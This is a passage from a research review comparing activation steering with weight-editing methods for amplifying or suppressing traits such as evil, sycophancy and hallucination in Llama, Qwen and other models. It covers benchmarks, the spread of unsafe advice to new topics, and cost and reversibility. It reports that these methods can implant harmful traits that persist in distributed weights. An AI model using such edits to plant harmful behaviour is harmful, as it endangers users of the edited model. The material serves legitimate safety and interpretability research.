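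A broader benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested 23 existing methods, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines, on two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures cover the target concept, language quality, other abilities, safety and dependence on training data. Learned interventions generally gave a better trade-off than vectors computed without training. But no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without causing more side effects overall. Steering does have one advantage over prompting, because one can increase its strength gradually.

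### Single traits

For character traits, the most direct comparison of steering with weight changes is in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. Perin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B evil, sycophantic, or prone to making things up (hallucination). They compared four main methods:

- **Steering** adds a mean-difference vector at one layer.
- **Training-free task vectors** write such vectors into the attention output matrices of several layers.
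- **Fine-tuned task vectors** come from training the model on its own answers that show the trait.
- **Contrastive weight steering** takes the difference between two fine-tuned copies, one trained on answers that show the trait and the other on answers that avoid it.

A language model scored the trait from 0 to 100. Each cell below lists the trait score, then the percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

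| Amplified trait | Base | Steering | Training-free | Fine-tuned | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0 / 68 / 77 | 14 / 67 / 76 | 63 / 68 / 76 | 96 / 65 / 60 | 91 / 68 / 74 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17 / 68 / 77 | 62 / 67 / 73 | 99 / 68 / 73 | 95 / 66 / 76 | 99 / 63 / 36 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 4 / 68 / 77 | 64 / 67 / 75 | 95 / 68 / 75 | 90 / 66 / 76 | 87 / 68 / 77 |
| Qwen, evil | 0 / 72 / 79 | 9 / 72 / 78 | 62 / 72 / 79 | 74 / 72 / 74 | 66 / 72 / 77 |
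| Qwen, hallucination | 11 / 72 / 79 | 89 / 72 / 72 | 100 / 71 / 74 | 74 / 71 / 80 | 100 / 71 / 64 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4 / 72 / 79 | 90 / 72 / 76 | 90 / 72 / 77 | 60 / 72 / 78 | 91 / 72 / 64 |

The fine-tuned task vector beat steering in four cases out of six. For "evil" on Llama, steering reached 14 and the fine-tuned vector 96, though the fine-tuned vector also lowered the mathematics score by 17 points. But for sycophancy on Qwen, steering reached 90 and the fine-tuned vector only 60.

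The comparison is not only between weights and activations, because the fine-tuned weights are trained and the steering vectors are not. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest that a trained steering vector would have done better. Tuning was also uneven. Perin and colleagues tried five strengths each for steering and training-free task vectors and eleven for contrastive weight steering, but they list none for the fine-tuned task vector, whose result of 60 on Qwen might be higher with a better λ.

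Training-free task vectors beat steering in five cases and almost tied in the sixth, even though they are made from the same kind of steering vector. To check whether editing more layers explained the difference, Perin and colleagues restricted both methods to layer 16 of Llama and tried the same range of strengths. The weight edit still gave more of the trait for a given drop in MMLU score. Perin and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from putting the vector into the weights. One possible reason is that the edit's strength then varies with the input, which also helped in Hsu and colleagues' experiments.

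MMLU and GSM8K also don't measure all of the damage. Perin and colleagues chose the strongest setting whose answers scored at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, and the training-free edits sometimes scored close to that minimum. On Llama, the hallucination edit left the MMLU score unchanged but lowered coherence from 90 to 74. The fine-tuned vector made the model hallucinate nearly as much, but with a coherence of 89 and a better mathematics score. It was arguably the better choice in this case.

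### Suppressing traits

To test suppression, Perin and colleagues used system prompts that told the models to show the trait. They reversed the sign of each change but kept the strengths they had chosen for amplification. In this test, a lower trait score is better. The base column gives only the trait score because the other two are the same as before.

| Suppressed trait | Base | Steering | Training-free | Fine-tuned | Contrastive |
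|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95 | 59 / 69 / 75 | 0 / 68 / 77 | 9 / 68 / 76 | 2 / 68 / 77 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 79 / 67 / 77 | 2 / 68 / 79 | 26 / 67 / 76 | 3 / 64 / 0 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 54 / 68 / 76 | 15 / 68 / 77 | 32 / 67 / 77 | 25 / 68 / 78 |
| Qwen, evil | 70 | 13 / 72 / 78 | 0 / 72 / 78 | 24 / 72 / 80 | 0 / 71 / 16 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 39 / 71 / 74 | 0 / 70 / 73 | 34 / 72 / 77 | 0 / 71 / 75 |
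| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 11 / 71 / 76 | 3 / 72 / 79 | 10 / 72 / 80 | 6 / 71 / 80 |

Steering was again much weaker on Llama, but on Qwen it was about as good as the fine-tuned task vector. Nobody retuned the strengths for suppression, so a larger multiplier might have helped on Llama.

Changing a model's weights to control one behaviour can still damage its other abilities. Contrastive weight steering removed hallucination from Llama but left it unable to do school mathematics. Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues' method for editing individual heads and neurons, lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 72% to 24% when used against hallucination, which is about the 25% expected from guessing.

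These edits may also be less precise than the low trait scores suggest. In Qwen, the training-free edit against hallucination also lowered the evil score from 70 to almost 0 and the sycophancy score from 65 to 7. The three traits may overlap inside the model, or the edit may weaken the system prompt's effect on the model, which would suppress any trait the prompt is meant to elicit.

### Several behaviours at once

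The methods differ more when changes are combined. This table shows the results when Perin and colleagues suppressed all three traits together by adding the separate changes.

| Model and method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, steering | 17 | 56 | 28 | 67 | 55 |
| Llama, training-free | 0 | 2 | 2 | 68 | 79 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0 | 45 | 6 | 60 | 33 |
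| Llama, contrastive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 61 | 2 |
| Qwen, steering | 1 | 29 | 3 | 71 | 6 |
| Qwen, training-free | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 3 | 32 | 7 | 72 | 74 |
| Qwen, contrastive | 0 | 0 | 7 | 70 | 61 |

Adding three steering vectors ruined Qwen's ability to do mathematics, and adding three fine-tuned task vectors did similar damage to Llama's. The training-free edits combined best, although on Llama, coherence on the sycophancy questions was 61 with their sum and 90 with the sycophancy edit alone.

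Kunda and colleagues found a much larger advantage for weights. They trained LoRAs to make three small models answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points, or in pompous, archaic language. Each behaviour had about 10,000 examples available. They then asked for every combination of the three and used classifiers to check for each requested behaviour. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it appeared.

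| Method | Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAs merged by task arithmetic | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 78.2 |
| First-order steering, one layer | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| First-order steering, all layers | 76.4 | 32.6 | 33.7 | 47.6 |
| Linear-AcT, one layer | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| Mean-difference vectors, one layer | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

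First-order steering, which converts LoRAs into vectors, did better on average than the five existing steering methods it was tested against. The best of those was Linear-AcT, which fits a linear map, so its shift depends on the activation instead of being a fixed vector. But most of the lead comes from Qwen. First-order steering beat the best existing method for each model by 30 points on Qwen, 1.5 on Mistral and 0.5 on Gemma.

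The gap between weights and steering arises partly because Kunda and colleagues changed every layer with the merged LoRAs but steered at only one layer in their main test. Steering at all layers closed over 60% of the gap on Qwen, but made results worse on Mistral and hardly changed them on Gemma. They did not try the other steering methods at all layers because doing so tends to degrade the text.

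Analogies were the hardest behaviour to steer. The merged LoRAs produced them in 74% of cases and first-order steering in 20%, while none of the existing methods reached 3%. An analogy has to fit the question and stay coherent over a whole answer, so producing one plausibly takes more than adding a constant vector at one layer.

Kunda and colleagues used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, which may not suit these models and behaviours. They also measured only whether the behaviour appeared, not whether the answers were still correct or coherent. The merged LoRAs' 78% shows stronger control, but we can't tell how much each method damaged the answers.

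### Spread to new situations

A change made for one situation can affect others, which is a serious problem if the behaviour is harmful. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other topics, such as cooking and do-it-yourself repairs.

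They first convert each percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. On this scale, with Φ⁻¹ standing for the conversion, the two rates lie close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate on trained topic)

A larger slope b means that the behaviour increases faster on the new topic as the model learns it on the trained topic. With all layers fine-tuned, different models and training settings fell near the same line for each pair of topics. Using LoRA or changing the weight decay, a common way to keep weights small, shifted the slope by at most 0.13 in Qwen 2.5 14B. These settings could reduce the spread to the new topic mainly by making the model learn less on the trained one.

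The choice of which layers to train had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If both lines pass through 50% on both topics, a model that answers 90% of medical questions unsafely would answer 79% of do-it-yourself questions unsafely if its early layers were trained, and 68% if its late layers were.

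Training the last layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of topics. Mukherjee and colleagues also matched runs that had learned the trained topic about equally well. Among runs that gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the trained topic, training the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers on new topics by a median of 28 percentage points. Across all matched runs, the median difference was only 2 points, because a model that has barely learned the behaviour has little of it to spread to new topics.

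Steering did not reproduce this pattern. The team took a Qwen 2.5 14B model fine-tuned to be unsafe and subtracted its average activations on safe medical answers from those on unsafe ones. They added the resulting vectors to the original model, one layer at a time and at seven strengths. Steering in the middle layers produced the largest number of unsafe answers, and steering in early or late layers often produced few. The slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. The team tested one model and one trait, and seven strengths are few for estimating a slope, so they could have missed a weak trend.

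Mukherjee and colleagues do not establish the cause. A weight change, unlike a fixed steering vector, may be able to respond to features that distinguish medical questions from repair questions, and training late layers may make this easier.

Choosing which layers to train does not limit the spread of every trait. Sycophancy spread almost completely to new topics whether the first or the last layers were trained. Limiting the spread can also be a drawback when the behaviour is useful. In Qwen trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, changes to early layers carried over better to other kinds of text and other languages.

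Yang and colleagues applied steering to prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English. The steering often still produced the target concept, but its side effects tended to be worse, with less fluent and less relevant answers.

### How far to trust the rankings

A method can look safer than it is if it is tuned and tested on the same questions. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used separate questions to tune and test mean-difference steering on four models and seven behaviours. For each behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strongest setting that appeared to lower scores on three general benchmarks by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To allow for chance, the lower end of a confidence interval had to stay within the limit. Raj then tested that setting unchanged on new questions.

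The gains in behaviour carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between old and new, but keeping the damage within the limit was harder. With a 1-point limit, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three benchmarks. This rose to 72.7% with a 3-point limit and 76.8% with a 5-point limit.

The 1-point result partly reflects how strict the test is. If steering changes 5% of 1,500 answers, equally often for better and worse, chance alone gives a margin of about one point, so a harmless setting could fail. Still, Raj found that settings that passed could damage abilities outside the three benchmarks.

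The authors' interests may also affect the results. Xu and colleagues, Perin and colleagues, and Kunda and colleagues each introduce a method, which usually comes out best or close to best in their own tests. They probably know how to get the most from it, and they choose the behaviours and the scores. Yang and colleagues and Raj evaluate existing steering methods and reach more cautious conclusions about them. Their work is a useful check on the claims for steering, but it doesn't show how well the new weight edits work.

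### Cost and reversibility

Steering vectors and training-free task vectors take the least compute to make, because neither needs fine-tuning. In Perin and colleagues' tests, all four methods used the same filtered answers, but the fine-tuned task vector also needed five training passes over the data, and contrastive weight steering needed two separate training runs.

First-order steering needs both fine-tuning and a further calculation, which Kunda and colleagues acknowledge is a practical limitation. Merging the LoRAs gives much stronger control, so converting them into vectors is useful mainly for leaving the weights unchanged or studying how the LoRAs affect the activations.

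Steering is the easiest to undo, because one just stops adding the vector. Its strength can also vary between users or change halfway through an answer. A LoRA kept separate from the base weights offers some of the same flexibility, since it can be scaled or switched off. Even a weight change that has been merged into the model can be subtracted again, apart from rounding errors, if someone has kept a copy of the change.

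People who receive only the edited weights cannot do this. That helps a developer who wants to suppress a harmful trait in a model that others will run, because those users could leave out a steering vector. It is also a risk, as Perin and colleagues point out, since the same method can add a harmful trait that stays in the model. But the edit is not necessarily permanent, since the robot policy quickly relearned a subtracted skill.
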